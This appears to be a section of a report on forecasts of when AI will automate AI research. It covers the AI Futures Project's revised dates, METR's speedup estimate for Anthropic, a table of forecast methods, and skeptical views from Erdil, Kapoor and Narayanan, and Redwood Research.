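The April 2026 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The December 2025 delay came mainly from changes to the model, which lowered its estimate of how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated. New evidence about AI mattered less.

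November's revision came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, which found models improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits the arithmetic, since $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.7. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

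| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

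The dates are close together, but most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic reports about itself, so those methods could all be wrong for the same reason. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3x. If AI accounted for the same 80% share of that acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.2x, the figure one version of the calculation assumes for May. The case for a sudden change since the spring would then be much weaker.

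The February date also depends on a level of research judgment that nobody measured. In the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup, AI's judgment in September 2026 typically equals a median human researcher's. Good judgment is one possible source of the extra progress in the model. *TasteVal* makes this level believable for experiments with a clear score. METR's estimate came from scores on well-specified tasks, so it can't confirm that agents' judgment is as good in other research.

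Cotra thinks the same report shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026 already looked too low by early March. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a single report. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

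### Why some forecasters expect a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does. In 2024 work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Erdil and others estimated that past software progress was not self-sustaining without further feedback from AI. AI now provides some of this feedback, so an explosion is still possible, but their estimate implies that the feedback would have to be strong.

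Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the fast forecasts for a different reason. They see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, METR's report could be accurate and still be of little use for predicting when AI can run a research project. Their own shadow evaluations fit this view, because the agents failed mainly on judgment, though the evaluations covered only two projects.

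Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It gives just under a 30% chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. These forecasts would be hard to reconcile if horizon growth alone determined the date of full automation. They make sense together if much of research can't be checked so easily, or needs ideas that these software tasks don't.
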